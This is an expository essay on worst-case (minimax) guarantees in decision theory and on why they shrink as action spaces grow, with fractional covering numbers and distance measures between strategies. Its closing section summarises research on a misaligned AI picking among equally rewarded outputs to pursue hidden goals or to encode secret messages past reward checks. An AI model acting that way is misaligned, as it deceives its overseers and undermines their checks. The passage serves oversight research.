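# Worst-case guarantees in large action spaces, and why they fall below the 50% of a yes-or-no choice

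## The worst-case game and why a yes-or-no choice guarantees 50%

A worst-case guarantee is the best result an agent can secure no matter what turns out to be true. Decision theorists calculate it by imagining an opponent who arranges the facts to make the agent do as badly as possible, then finding the way of choosing that does best against that opponent. When one of two options is right, the guarantee is 50%, because an agent that tosses a fair coin has that chance of being right whichever option the opponent picks. With more options, the guarantee can be far lower. If only one of n options is right and the opponent decides which, no method guarantees more than a 1/n chance of choosing it, or one in a million when there are a million options.

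Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) describes a factory inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods. The inspector should accept the batch if the share of defective units is below a certain threshold and reject it otherwise, but does not know the share. Wald lets the inspector test a sample first. Suppose instead that the inspector has no time to test and must choose without evidence.

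The action space A is the set of actions from which the agent must choose one. Here it contains two actions, accept and reject, which makes it Boolean. The state s, from a set S, is whatever the agent does not know: the lot is good, or the lot is bad. The payoff u(a, s) is what action a yields in state s, and for the time being it is 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong. The pessimising adversary is the imagined opponent, who picks from S whatever state is worst for the agent. The agent, for its part, need not settle on one action. It may use a mixed strategy p, a probability distribution over actions from which it then draws the action it takes. The guarantee v is

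v = maxₚ minₛ Σₐ p(a) · u(a, s)

The innermost part of the formula, the sum, is the agent's expected payoff for a given mixed strategy in a given state. With payoffs of 1 and 0, this is the probability of being right. The adversary picks the state that minimizes the sum, and the agent, expecting this, picks the mixed strategy that makes the minimum as large as possible. If the inspector could test a sample, the formula would stay the same, but each "action" would be a decision rule, which is a plan that fixes in advance what to do after each possible test result.

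### Why imagine an opponent

John von Neumann published the central theorem on such games in 1928. His subject was parlour games between two people with directly opposed interests. In these zero-sum games one player wins exactly what the other loses. Wald carried the idea over to statistics, where nobody sits on the other side of the table. He had outlined a general theory of statistical decisions in 1939 and recognised its connection with games in 1945, and his 1950 book sets out the correspondence item by item. Nature is the first player and chooses the true distribution of the data. The experimenter is the second player and chooses a decision rule. The experimenter's expected loss, which Wald calls the risk, is what Nature wins. The construction has since become standard, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* entry defines it in much the same terms. (Wald works with losses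 and so minimises a maximum, hence "minimax". An agent that works with payoffs maximises a minimum. The two differ only in sign.)

Wald concedes that the analogy with a game breaks down because Nature has no wish to harm the experimenter. He claims only that an experimenter who cannot know Nature's choice may reasonably behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". The alternative, maximising expected payoff, requires a probability for every state. Wald argues that in many statistical problems nobody is entitled to assume that such a prior distribution exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. The worst-case calculation requires only a list of the possible states. A far-fetched state on the list therefore counts as much as a likely one, which is the usual objection to the method.

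### Tossing a coin

With two actions and two states, the payoffs fit into a small table.

| | The lot is good | The lot is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the inspector accepts the lot. The inspector is right with probability p if the lot is good and 1 − p if it is bad. The adversary picks the case where the inspector is less likely to be right, so the guarantee is the smaller of the two probabilities. An inspector who always accepts has a guarantee of 0, because the lot may be bad, and one who accepts 70% of the time has a guarantee of 30%. Raising one probability lowers the other, so the smaller one is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/2. The inspector can therefore guarantee a 50% chance of being right by flipping a fair coin.

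No method can guarantee more than one half. Suppose the adversary also tosses a coin, so that the lot is good or bad with equal probability. An inspector who accepts with probability p is then right with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which equals one half for every p. A method that did better than one half in both states would also do better on average over the two, so no such method exists. Since the agent can guarantee one half but no more, v = 1/2.

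This game is known as matching pennies. In the version in Lovász and Young's *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties*, both players choose 1 or 2, and the agent pays the adversary one unit if the choices match. An agent that always chooses 1 will lose every round once the adversary notices the pattern. If it chooses at random with equal probabilities, its expected loss is at most 1/2, whatever the adversary does. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same game with a gain of M for one outcome and a loss of M for the other. The agent's worst-case expected payoff is −M without randomising and 0 with it. Zero is midway between −M and M, as 1/2 is between 0 and 1, so this is the same result on a different scale.

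The 50% guarantee depends on both errors being equally bad. Suppose that accepting a bad lot is a loss of 3 and rejecting a good one is a loss of 1. An inspector who flips a fair coin has an expected loss of 1.5 if the lot is bad. Accepting with probability 1/4 reduces the expected loss to 0.75 whether the lot is good or bad. This is the lowest worst-case loss available, although the inspector will be right only a quarter of the time when the lot is good. Some errors may not be comparable. Wald mentions decisions in which one mistake leads to deaths and the other loses money, and he allows the experimenter to set a ceiling on the probability of one kind of error. An inspector with no evidence can't tell good lots from bad, so a 5% ceiling on accepting bad lots means being right about good lots at most 5% of the time.

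The even split in the inspector's problem comes from the symmetry of its payoff table, and equal probabilities are not the best choice in every problem. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues study a policy maker who has to choose where to run a trial before recommending the policy elsewhere. Choosing the site uniformly at random tends not to give the best protection against the worst case. When one candidate site is the closest match to every place the policy maker cares about, the best strategy puts almost all the probability on that site.

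### The minimax theorem

Two separate arguments met at one half in the inspector's problem, one from the agent's side and one from the adversary's. Von Neumann proved that they always meet when both sides have finitely many options. If q stands for a probability distribution over states and U(p, q) for the expected payoff when the agent uses p and the adversary uses q, the theorem is

maxₚ min_q U(p, q) = min_q maxₚ U(p, q)

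On the left, the agent announces its mixed strategy first and the adversary replies; on the right, the adversary goes first. Moving second can never hurt, so the left side is no larger than the right. The nontrivial part of the theorem is that the two sides are equal.

Lovász and Young derive this from Farkas' lemma, which states that a system of linear inequalities either has a solution or has a weighted sum that is a contradiction. The requirement that the agent's mixed strategy yield at least t in every state is such a system, with one inequality for each state, plus the conditions that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. If the system has no solution, the lemma gives weights on the states. Rescaled to add up to one, these weights form a distribution over states under which every action yields less than t. So either the agent can secure t, or the adversary can hold the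 agent below t.

Beyond the arithmetic of the coin, the theorem mainly provides a way to prove that a guarantee cannot be improved. To show that no guarantee can exceed t, we need only find one distribution over states under which no single action has an average payoff above t. Mixtures of actions cannot do better, because their payoffs are averages of the payoffs of single actions. By the theorem, every finite game has a distribution for which this bound equals the best guarantee, so such a proof always exists. Lovász and Young apply the method to algorithms that make random choices. To show that any such algorithm must read a large number of bits on some input, they construct a random distribution of inputs on which every algorithm without random choices must read that many.

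Wald also concludes that when the two sides of the equation agree and both players use their worst-case strategies, neither can gain by learning the other's strategy. He shows that, under fairly general conditions, the worst-case rule is also the best rule for someone who holds the "least favorable" prior, the belief about the states that makes the best achievable result as bad as possible. In the inspector's case, this is the belief that good and bad lots are equally likely. An agent that refuses to assign probabilities therefore chooses a strategy that is best under the most pessimistic probabilities. But a rule that is best under those probabilities need not be a worst-case rule. An inspector who believes the odds are even expects to be right just as often by accepting every lot as by tossing a coin, but accepting every lot guarantees nothing.

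The restriction to finite games matters because the equation can fail in infinite ones. In Wald's counterexample, both players name a positive integer, and whoever names the larger number wins one unit from the other. If the agent commits to a distribution first, an adversary who knows it can name a number so large that the agent will almost never reach it. The agent's guarantee, the left side of the equation, is therefore −1, the worst result in the game. If the adversary commits first, the same reasoning makes the right side +1. Some infinite games do satisfy the equation. Wald cites an earlier result by Ville that the two sides are equal if both players choose from closed intervals of numbers and the payoff is continuous.

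### What the adversary knows, and when

So far the adversary has known the agent's mixed strategy. Lovász and Young state explicitly that the agent fixes its probabilities and the adversary then chooses, knowing them. This knowledge does not hurt an agent that tosses a fair coin. Knowing that the inspector will accept with probability one half does not help a malicious supplier decide whether to pack good units or bad ones. The guarantee would be no higher if the adversary knew nothing, because it has to hold in every state, including one the adversary picks by luck.

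Matters are quite different if the adversary sees which action the agent has drawn and can still choose the state. Imagine a supplier who learns how the coin fell and has time to swap the goods. If the inspector is going to accept, the lot will be bad, and if the inspector is going to reject, it will be good. In the formula, the minimum moves inside the sum:

v = maxₚ Σₐ p(a) · minₛ u(a, s)

Each of the two actions is wrong in one of the states, so every term is 0 and the guarantee is 0. Randomising does not help against such an adversary in any game, because the sum is now an average of the worst cases of single actions. The agent does at least as well by taking the action whose worst case is the least bad.

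A coin therefore protects the agent only if the state is settled before the draw becomes known and the adversary cannot predict the draw. A random number generator is no better than an open announcement if the supplier can work out its output in advance. The state is already settled when the unknown is an existing fact, such as the contents of a sealed crate, but it may not be when the world can react to what the agent does.

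Even when both conditions hold, the 50% guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any single result. After the coin toss, the inspector accepts or rejects a particular lot, and in the worst case that decision is wrong.

### Why two actions are special

If exactly one of two actions is right, ruling out one identifies the other, which is not the case with three or more actions. Suppose a colleague has examined the lot and always gives the wrong verdict. The inspector, knowing this, can do the opposite and always be right. More generally, a source that is right with a known probability c lets the inspector be right with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is larger. A source that is wrong nine times out of ten is therefore as useful as one that is right nine times out of ten, and only a source that is right exactly half the time is useless. This works only if the inspector knows how reliable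 the colleague is. If the adversary can decide each time whether the verdict is true, the inspector can again guarantee only 50%, by flipping a coin.

If only one of ten lots is good, a colleague who always points to a bad one rules out just that lot. The inspector can then guess at random among the other nine and succeed with probability 1/9, hardly better than the 1/10 chance without the colleague. If the colleague were always right, the inspector would know which lot is good. In general, ruling out one of n actions leaves n − 1.

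This asymmetry also arises in machine learning. In *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*, Freund and Schapire (1996) tested AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by a weighted vote. The first version requires every weak classifier to have an error below 50%. With k possible labels, a random guess has an expected error of 1 − 1/k. For two labels this is 50%, so a classifier need only be slightly better than chance. For ten labels it is 90%, and getting below 50% may be difficult.

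Freund and Schapire dealt with this by breaking the large choice into pairs. The second version of AdaBoost compares the correct label with one incorrect label at a time, and a classifier may name several plausible labels instead of just one. With handwritten digits, for example, it may be hard to tell a 7 from a 9 but easy to rule out the rest. A classifier that gives every label the same score has an error of exactly 1/2 on the revised measure, however many labels there are. But the guarantee for the combined classifier still depends on the number of labels, k, because the upper bound on its training error contains a factor of k − 1.

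## How the guarantee depends on the number of actions and on which ones are acceptable

Flipping a coin gives the inspector an even chance of being right because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose instead that n lots have arrived, exactly one of them is good, and the inspector must pick one without testing any. By picking uniformly at random, the inspector can guarantee a 1/n chance of finding the good lot, whichever it is.

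No method can guarantee more than 1/n. If the adversary also draws at random, so that each lot is equally likely to be the good one, every lot has a 1/n chance of being right, and so does any mixture of lots. The same bound follows more directly from the fact that the inspector's n probabilities add up to 1. At least one of them is no larger than 1/n, and the adversary can make that lot the good one. The guarantee is therefore exactly 1/n. With infinitely many lots, one for every positive integer, it is zero. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, describes this case as an infinite version of matching pennies. The adversary can push the inspector's chance below any positive number by drawing the good lot at random from a large enough set, but has no best mixture, because a larger set always lowers the chance further.

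Often more than one action is acceptable, for instance because anything close enough to the ideal is good enough. The acceptable set of a state s, written Aₛ, is the set of actions that count as right in that state. Suppose that m of the n lots are good and that the adversary may choose any m. If the inspector picks a lot at random, it is good with probability m/n. The inspector cannot guarantee more, because an adversary who chooses the m good lots at random gives every lot the same m/n chance of being good. In problems of this kind, the guarantee therefore depends only on the share of actions that are acceptable. It is 30% with three good lots among ten, and 50% with half a million good lots among a million, as it was with two actions.

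### Several choices at once

Large action spaces often arise when several small choices must be made together. Suppose the inspector must give a verdict on each of ten lots, any of which may be good or bad. An action is now a list of ten verdicts, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such lists. If the inspection succeeds only when all ten verdicts are right, exactly one list is acceptable in each state, and the guarantee is 1/1,024. For d yes-or-no choices the guarantee is 2^(−d), which is less than one in a million for twenty lots.

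If the payoff is instead the share of verdicts that are right, an inspector who tosses a fair coin for each lot expects to get half of them right in every state. An adversary who sets the state of each lot by a fair coin toss can keep the inspector from expecting more than half. The guarantee is therefore 1/2 rather than 1/1,024, even though the actions and states are the same.

The scoring also determines what kind of randomness the inspector needs. When each verdict earns separate credit, the inspector can toss a single coin and accept all ten lots or reject all ten, because each verdict still has an even chance of being right. Under all-or-nothing scoring, that single toss guarantees nothing, since the adversary can mix good lots with bad ones. The inspector then needs ten independent tosses, which make all 1,024 lists equally likely. If nine right verdicts out of ten are enough, 11 lists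 are acceptable in each state, and the guarantee rises to only about 1.1%.

More generally, if two problems have guarantees v₁ and v₂ and the agent must get both right, the combined guarantee is v₁ · v₂. The agent achieves this by using its best mixed strategy for each problem independently, and the adversary can prevent it from doing better by doing the same. An inspector who must find the one good lot among ten and also decide whether a separate lot is good can guarantee a 1/10 × 1/2, or 5%, chance of getting both right.

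This multiplication requires that any state of one problem can occur with any state of the other. If all ten lots come from a single production run and are either all good or all bad, the adversary has only two states to choose from. The inspector can then toss one coin to decide whether to call every lot good or every lot bad, and has a 50% chance of getting all ten verdicts right, even though there are still 1,024 possible lists of verdicts.

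### Why extra actions do no harm by themselves

Extra actions cannot lower the agent's guarantee if the set of states stays the same, although the formula 1/n seems to imply that they do. The agent can give every new action a probability of zero and keep its old guarantee. For example, an inspector who may also return a batch to the supplier has three actions instead of two, but can still guarantee at least one half by tossing a coin between the original two.

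New states lower the guarantee because the agent's mixed strategy has to work in every state, so each new one adds a condition to meet. Holzman uses this in a proof, where the value of the game never rises as he adds the opponent's options one at a time. In the search for one good lot among n, each new lot adds both an action and a state. An eleventh lot gives the inspector one more option, but it also gives the adversary a state in which every earlier lot is wrong.

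If every state has at least one acceptable action, the two counts set a minimum for the guarantee:

v ≥ 1 / min(|A|, |S|)

An agent that chooses uniformly at random among |A| actions picks an acceptable one with probability at least 1/|A|. If there are |S| possible states, it can instead draw a state uniformly at random and take an action that is acceptable in that state. This succeeds with probability at least 1/|S|, the chance of drawing the true state. With two states, the guarantee is therefore at least 1/2, even if there are a million actions. Likewise, an agent that does not know which of k advisers is right can guarantee a success probability of 1/k by following one at random, however many actions they can recommend.

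When there are few states, most actions in a large space are duplicates, because two actions that are acceptable in exactly the same states are interchangeable. Holzman points out that a player facing n states therefore has at most 2ⁿ distinct actions. With two states, an action can be acceptable in both, only in the first, only in the second, or in neither. If some action is acceptable in both states, the guarantee is 1. Otherwise, as long as each state has an acceptable action, it is exactly 1/2. With three states there are eight kinds of action, and under the same condition the guarantee can only be 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

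The sizes of the acceptable sets narrow the range further. Füredi (1988), in *Matchings and Covers in Hypergraphs*, gives a pair of inequalities that translate into

m / |A| ≤ v ≤ D / |S|

where m is the size of the smallest acceptable set and D is the largest number of states in which any one action is acceptable. The lower bound comes from an agent that treats all actions alike, and the upper bound from an adversary that treats all states alike. They coincide when all acceptable sets have the same size and every action is acceptable in equally many states.

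In lopsided problems, drawing evenly from all the actions can guarantee far less than the best strategy does. Suppose there are a thousand actions and two possible states. In the first state only the first action is acceptable, and in the second only the other 999 are. An agent that draws evenly from all thousand guarantees only a 1/1,000 chance of an acceptable action, because the adversary will choose the first state. If the agent instead chooses with equal probability between the first action and any one of the others, it guarantees a 1/2 chance.

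The guarantee can also be high when the numbers of actions and states are both huge. *Fractional and Circular Separation Dimension of Graphs* (Loeb and West, 2016) studies a problem about ordering the points of a network. In a version with people, a photographer has to line up twenty guests in a row. The adversary has two separate pairs of guests in mind, and the row is acceptable if both members of one pair stand ahead of both members of the other. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rows and 14,535 ways to choose the two pairs, so the bound based on these two counts gives a guarantee of only 1/14,535.

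A random row does far better. Only the order of the four named guests matters, and 8 of their 24 orders keep the pairs apart, so the chance of success is 1/3. The photographer cannot guarantee more than this, because the adversary can pick any four guests and choose at random among the three ways to divide them into pairs, and every row separates exactly one of the three. The guarantee is therefore 1/3 for any number of guests from four up.

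The guarantee can even rise with the number of guests. Suppose the guests sit at a round table and the adversary may name only pairs of neighbours. The photographer can cut the circle at a random point and straighten it into a row. This fails only if the cut separates the members of a named pair, so it succeeds with probability (n − 2)/n for n guests. Loeb and West prove that this is the best possible guarantee. It is 50% for four guests and 98% for a hundred.

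### The exact rule

The numbers of actions and states put limits on the guarantee, but its exact value depends on how the acceptable sets overlap. Finding it is a linear programme, a problem of making one sum as large or as small as possible subject to linear inequalities:

maximise v, subject to Σ_{a ∈ Aₛ} p(a) ≥ v for every state s, with p(a) ≥ 0 and Σₐ p(a) = 1

The first condition requires the mixed strategy p to hit every acceptable set with probability at least v. Now divide all the probabilities by v and write t(a) for p(a)/v. Each acceptable set then has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight on all actions is 1/v. Making v as large as possible is the same as making this total as small as possible:

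minimise Σₐ t(a), subject to Σ_{a ∈ Aₛ} t(a) ≥ 1 for every state s, with t(a) ≥ 0

The minimum is the fractional hitting number τ*, the least total weight on actions that gives every acceptable set a weight of at least one. Going back is just as easy. If some weights satisfy the conditions and have total T, dividing them by T gives a mixed strategy that guarantees at least 1/T. Hence

v = 1/τ*

The weights can be represented as a list of actions, with repeats allowed. Suppose the list has k entries and, in every state, at least j of them are acceptable. An agent that draws an entry at random is then right with probability at least j/k. Loeb and West define their version of τ* as the smallest possible ratio k/j. In a finite problem, some finite list always reaches this minimum, because a linear programme with whole-number coefficients has a rational optimal solution.

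Mathematicians studied τ* as a property of hypergraphs before they used it in games of this kind. A hypergraph is a set of points and a collection of subsets, called edges. Here the points are the actions and the edges are the acceptable sets. Hypergraph researchers usually call τ* the fractional covering number. Lovász (1975), in *On the ratio of optimal integral and fractional covers*, compared it with its whole-number counterpart, and Füredi surveyed what was known by 1988. Loeb and West credit a book by Scheinerman and Ullman with translating it into a game.

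### The adversary's best mixture

The adversary has a linear programme too. It puts weights w(s) on the states, and for every action the states that accept it may have a total weight of at most 1:

maximise Σₛ w(s), subject to Σ_{s : a ∈ Aₛ} w(s) ≤ 1 for every action a, with w(s) ≥ 0

If the adversary divides such weights by their total W, they become a mixture of states under which no action is acceptable with probability above 1/W. The larger the total, the lower the adversary can hold the agent. Füredi shows in one line that W can never exceed the total of the agent's weights:

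Σₛ w(s) ≤ Σₛ w(s) Σ_{a ∈ Aₛ} t(a) = Σₐ t(a) Σ_{s : a ∈ Aₛ} w(s) ≤ Σₐ t(a)

The first inequality holds because every acceptable set has a weight of at least 1. The next step only changes the order of summation. The second inequality holds because, for each action, the states in which it is acceptable have a total weight of at most 1.

The two programmes are duals of each other, so the adversary's maximum equals the agent's minimum by the duality theorem of linear programming. Schrijver (1979), in *Fractional Packing and Covering*, writes both programmes with the same table of ones and zeros, which is the payoff table in the inspector's problem. The equality is the minimax theorem again, with weights in place of probabilities, so if the agent's weights and the adversary's weights have the same total, both sets are optimal. The best weights for three problems are as follows.

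| Problem | Weights on actions | Weights on states | τ* | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, one right | 1 each | 1 each | 2 | 1/2 |
| n actions, one right | 1 each | 1 each | n | 1/n |
| Five actions in a ring, each state accepts two neighbours | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 5/2 | 2/5 |

The ring is like a five-sided building where a guard must stand at one corner while an intruder climbs one of the walls. From any corner, the guard can see the two walls that meet there. Each wall has two corners and each corner joins two walls, so a weight of 1/2 on every corner gives each wall a total of 1, and a weight of 1/2 on every wall gives each corner a total of 1. Both sets of weights add up to 5/2, so the guard can guarantee a 2/5 chance of seeing the intruder by choosing a corner at random.

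Finding the exact guarantee for the ring requires fractions. Three corners are enough to watch all five walls, but a guard who chooses at random among them guarantees only 1/3, because some walls are visible from just one of the three. The intruder can pick two walls with no corner in common and toss a coin between them, so the guard can guarantee at most 1/2. The true value lies between 1/3 and 1/2. For a ring of 2k + 1 actions, Füredi gives τ* = k + 1/2, halfway between the whole-number answers k and k + 1.

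*On the Fractional Covering Number of Hypergraphs* (Chung, Füredi and colleagues, 1988) examines which values τ* can take. If each state has at most two acceptable actions, 2τ* is a whole number, so the guarantee is 2 divided by a whole number. If states can have up to three, the only possible guarantees of one half or more are 1, 3/4, 2/3, 3/5, 4/7, 5/9 and 1/2. With no limit on the number of acceptable actions, the guarantee can be any fraction above 0 and up to 1, as the m/n problem shows.

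### Shortlists, and states that can be left out

An agent with many actions might choose with equal probability from a shortlist, a set that contains at least one acceptable action for every state. If the shortest such list has τ actions, this guarantees a success probability of at least 1/τ. That guarantee can be much lower than the best mixed strategy's. For example, an inspector might have to pick a good lot from twenty, of which any ten may be good. The shortlist needs eleven lots, since any ten could all be bad, and in the worst case only one of the eleven is good. The inspector then succeeds with probability 1/11, compared with 1/2 when drawing from all twenty.

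The loss has a limit. *A Sharp Bound on the Ratio Between Optimal Integer and Fractional Covers* attributes to Johnson and to Lovász a proof that τ is at most 1 + ln D times τ*, where D is again the largest number of states in which any single action is acceptable. The same paper derives a bound on τ/τ* from the number of actions alone. This bound is 5.5 for twenty actions, and the twenty lots reach it exactly, with τ = 11 and τ* = 2.

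Finding the shortest list is also harder than finding the best mixture. Füredi notes that computing τ for an arbitrary hypergraph is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody expects a fast method that works in all cases. The fractional version is a linear programme, which standard methods such as the simplex algorithm can solve. An agent that may randomise therefore gets a better guarantee from an easier calculation, provided that someone can write out the actions and acceptable sets. With 2^d lists of verdicts, writing them out soon becomes impractical as d grows, unless the problem has symmetry to exploit.

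Many states can drop out of the calculation, because Füredi proves that some subset of the states, no larger than the number of actions, always has the same τ* as the full set. With twenty lots of which any ten may be good, there are 184,756 states. Suppose the lots are arranged in a circle and only the twenty states in which the good lots are ten neighbours are allowed. Every lot is good in ten of these states, so an adversary who chooses among them at random still limits the inspector to a 1/2 chance of picking a good lot. Removing the other 184,736 states doesn't improve the inspector's guarantee, so whether ruling out states helps an agent depends on which ones it rules out.

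Holzman shows that in infinite problems the agent's guarantee is still 1/τ*, if "guarantee" means a level the agent can approach as closely as it likes. But the adversary's maximum may be smaller than τ* in these problems. In Wald's larger-number game, for example, τ* is infinite and the adversary's maximum is 1.

Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, showed that in a broad class of right-or-wrong games, this kind of gap can arise only if the game contains a copy of the larger-number game. Holzman removed the restriction to that class. It follows that there is no gap if every state accepts only finitely many actions. The search for one good lot in an endless supply meets this condition, and its value is zero whichever side commits first.

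### When the adversary has to guess

A large action space helps an agent that wants to avoid being found. Suppose a courier must take one of n roads and a robber waits on one of them. Every road but one is acceptable, so m is n − 1 and the guarantee is (n − 1)/n. The courier gets through 50% of the time with two roads, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The robber in the same game has the inspector's problem of finding one good lot among n, and succeeds with probability 1/n. With two roads, the courier and the robber have equal chances.

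Von Neumann studied a game of this type, called hide-and-seek, in 1953. One player hides in a cell of a square grid. The other names a row or column and, if the hider is in it, wins the amount written in the hider's cell. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) recounts that he used the game to solve the assignment problem, which asks how to match people to jobs so that the total value is as high as possible.

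Suppose every cell of an n-by-n grid contains the number 1. A seeker who names a row at random finds the hider with probability 1/n. A hider who picks a diagonal cell at random is also found with probability 1/n, because each row and each column contains exactly one diagonal cell. The hider in a ten-by-ten grid has a hundred places to hide but escapes only 90% of the time, as often as a courier with ten roads, because the seeker can search ten cells at once. In *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Dulmage and Peck called the version with an infinite grid "dull" if the amounts are bounded, because its value is zero, which means the seeker can expect to win nothing.

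So far all hiding places have been equally good, but real options rarely are. Creasey (2022), in *Two hide-search games with rapid strategies for multiple parallel searches*, considers an agent that must choose quickly and unpredictably among options of unequal value while an adversary hides a penalty under one of them. For example, four options might be worth 10, 9, 8 and 2, with a penalty of 6. An agent that always takes the best option gets 4, because the adversary will put the penalty there. If it chooses between the best two with equal probability, it is guaranteed an average of at least 6.5, which is their average value of 9.5 less half the penalty. The guarantee rises to 7 if it chooses evenly among the best three, but falls to 5.75 if it includes all four.

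The agent should therefore mix the best three options and ignore the fourth. If the adversary places the penalty under the best three with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, each of them is worth 7 on average and the fourth is worth 2, so the agent cannot guarantee more than 7. An extra option makes the agent harder to predict, but it is worth using only if its value is not too far below the others.

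### What a wrong action costs

Suppose now that a right action earns 1 and a wrong one costs L. For an agent that has to find the one right action among n, the best worst-case expected payoff is

1/n − (1 − 1/n)L

The best mixed strategy is the same as before, because the expected payoff increases with the probability of being right. If L is 1, the strategy's expected payoff is 0 with two actions, −0.8 with ten and −0.998 with a thousand. If L is 10, it is −4.5, −8.9 and −9.989. As the number of actions grows, the expected payoff approaches −L, the payoff for always being wrong.

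Many agents can also decline to choose. The inspector might leave every lot in the warehouse, for example. Suppose this default action yields the same payoff c in every state. The agent can always take it, so its guarantee cannot fall below c, however many other actions there are. Nor can the agent gain by mixing the default with guesses. If the adversary makes every action equally likely to be the right one, each guess is worth 1/n − (1 − 1/n)L and the default is worth c, so no mixture is worth more than the larger of the two. The guarantee is

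max( c, 1/n − (1 − 1/n)L )

If the default is worth 0, guessing beats it only if L is less than 1/(n − 1). With two actions, the loss from a mistake must be smaller than the gain from a right action. With ten, it must be less than a ninth of that gain, and with a million, less than about a millionth. For other patterns of acceptable sets, the threshold is 1/(τ* − 1). For example, the guard at the five-sided building should take up a post only if the loss from looking the wrong way is less than two thirds of the gain from catching the intruder.

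An agent that follows this rule in a large action space will nearly always take the default. This avoids the loss L but reduces its probability of being right from 1/n to zero. The default's own worst case also limits this protection. If one of the lots contains medicine that a hospital needs today, leaving everything in the warehouse may be the worst mistake available, and one such state on the list is enough for the adversary to remove the floor at c.

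## Why subtle failures cannot be described without a measure of closeness between actions

When there are only two actions, the wrong one is always the opposite of the right one. An inspector who should accept a batch but rejects it, for example, had no verdict in between to choose. Larger action spaces can contain actions that are wrong but close to the right one.

Suppose the inspector has accepted a batch of medicine and must now write its label. The right label is "Store below 8 °C", and "Keep below 8 °C" would do just as well, but "Store below 80 °C" could ruin the medicine. A model that only records whether two labels are identical treats both alternatives alike, because each differs from the right label. The model can mark the last label as wrong by leaving it out of the acceptable set, but it cannot represent that this label is one keystroke away from a right one and might therefore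 get past a tired proofreader.

Expressing this requires a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to each pair of actions. One example is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, the dangerous label is at distance 1 from the right one, and the harmless rewording is at distance 5. A metric adds nothing in a Boolean space, because the two actions have only one distance between them and its size just sets the unit. With three or more actions, some pairs can be closer together than others.

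### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

An agent that randomises needs a distance between mixed strategies as well as between single actions. Two common ones differ in whether they take the metric into account. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions E:

TV(P, Q) = max_E |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

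The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn P into Q:

W(P, Q) = min_π Σ_{a,b} π(a, b) · d(a, b)

Here d is the metric and π is a plan for moving probability, with π(a, b) the amount moved from action a to action b. The amounts leaving each action a must add up to P(a), and the amounts arriving at each action b must add up to Q(b). If P and Q were two heaps of sand, W would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other.

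Now let P always choose action a and Q always choose a different action b, at a distance δ from a. The set that contains only a has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the total variation distance is 1. The only plan moves all the probability from a to b, so the Wasserstein distance is δ. As b approaches a, the Wasserstein distance shrinks towards zero, while the total variation distance stays at 1 until b equals a.

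Total variation is the Wasserstein distance for the metric in which any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart. For a yes-or-no choice, the two measures differ only by a constant factor. If one inspector accepts with probability p and another with probability q, the total variation distance is |p − q|, and the Wasserstein distance is |p − q| times the distance between the two verdicts.

The two measures also give different bounds on the loss. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing P with Q changes the expected payoff by at most TV(P, Q). If the payoff is also Lipschitz, meaning that it differs between two actions by at most a constant L times the distance between them, the expected payoff changes by at most L · W(P, Q), which can be a tighter bound. Suppose a refrigerator should be at 5 °C and each degree of error lowers the payoff by at most 0.02. An agent that always sets it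 to 5.1 °C is at a total variation distance of 1 from the right strategy, so the first bound allows the entire payoff to be lost. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, so the second bound limits the loss to 0.002.

### When a small change does great harm

In the refrigerator example, closeness helps the agent because nearby settings have similar payoffs. The agent only has to get close to the best setting, so the number of settings worth considering depends on how many are needed to come near every point of the range (the covering number).

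A subtle failure is an action that differs little from a good one by the measure the agent can check, yet has a much worse result. If the two actions are a distance r apart and the payoff falls by Δ between them, the constant L must be at least Δ/r. For the label, Δ and r are both 1, so L is at least 1, and changing one character may lose the entire payoff. Such a constant always exists when the number of actions is finite, but here it is too large to rule anything out.

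The same payoff may change much less abruptly with distance under another metric. If distance is the difference in maximum storage temperature, "Keep below 8 °C" is at distance 0 from the right label and "Store below 80 °C" is at distance 72. A pharmacist who compares temperatures will find the error at once, while a proofreader who counts changed characters will worry more about the harmless rewording. Whether a failure is subtle therefore depends on which metric the checker can use.

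### Many outputs with the same reward

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) study this kind of failure in AI systems on tasks such as coding and research advice, where many outputs earn the same high reward. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could choose among these outputs the ones that serve those goals. It might write working code that makes a later attack easier, or give sound advice on which experiments to run while consistently leaving out something the researchers have overlooked. Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem and limit it to low-stakes tasks, in which no single failure is catastrophic and the danger is that many outputs will serve the same hidden goal.

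In Pfau and Irving's formal version, the system receives an input x and returns an output y with a visible reward R(x, y) between 0 and 1. Its average reward must stay within a small margin of a near-optimal system's. Within that margin, it may pursue a secret second reward or use its choice of output to pass on hidden information. A choice among N equally rewarded outputs can carry up to log₂ N bits, so a choice among 1,024 interchangeable versions of a program can carry a ten-bit message. Pfau and Irving argue that a system unable to send much information this way could not easily pursue a secret reward either.

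A commenter objected that the research advice is a case of ordinary underperformance. If people could recognise the omission, they would prefer advice that mentions the overlooked point in a side-by-side comparison, and developers could build that preference into the reward. The authors replied that this would still leave two kinds of case. A harmful output may be easy for the system to find but hard for anyone to explain to a human judge. And a judge who can assess each step may still miss an attack that the system prepares over many steps. Better checking makes some subtle failures visible, but it has to cover sequences of outputs as well as single outputs.

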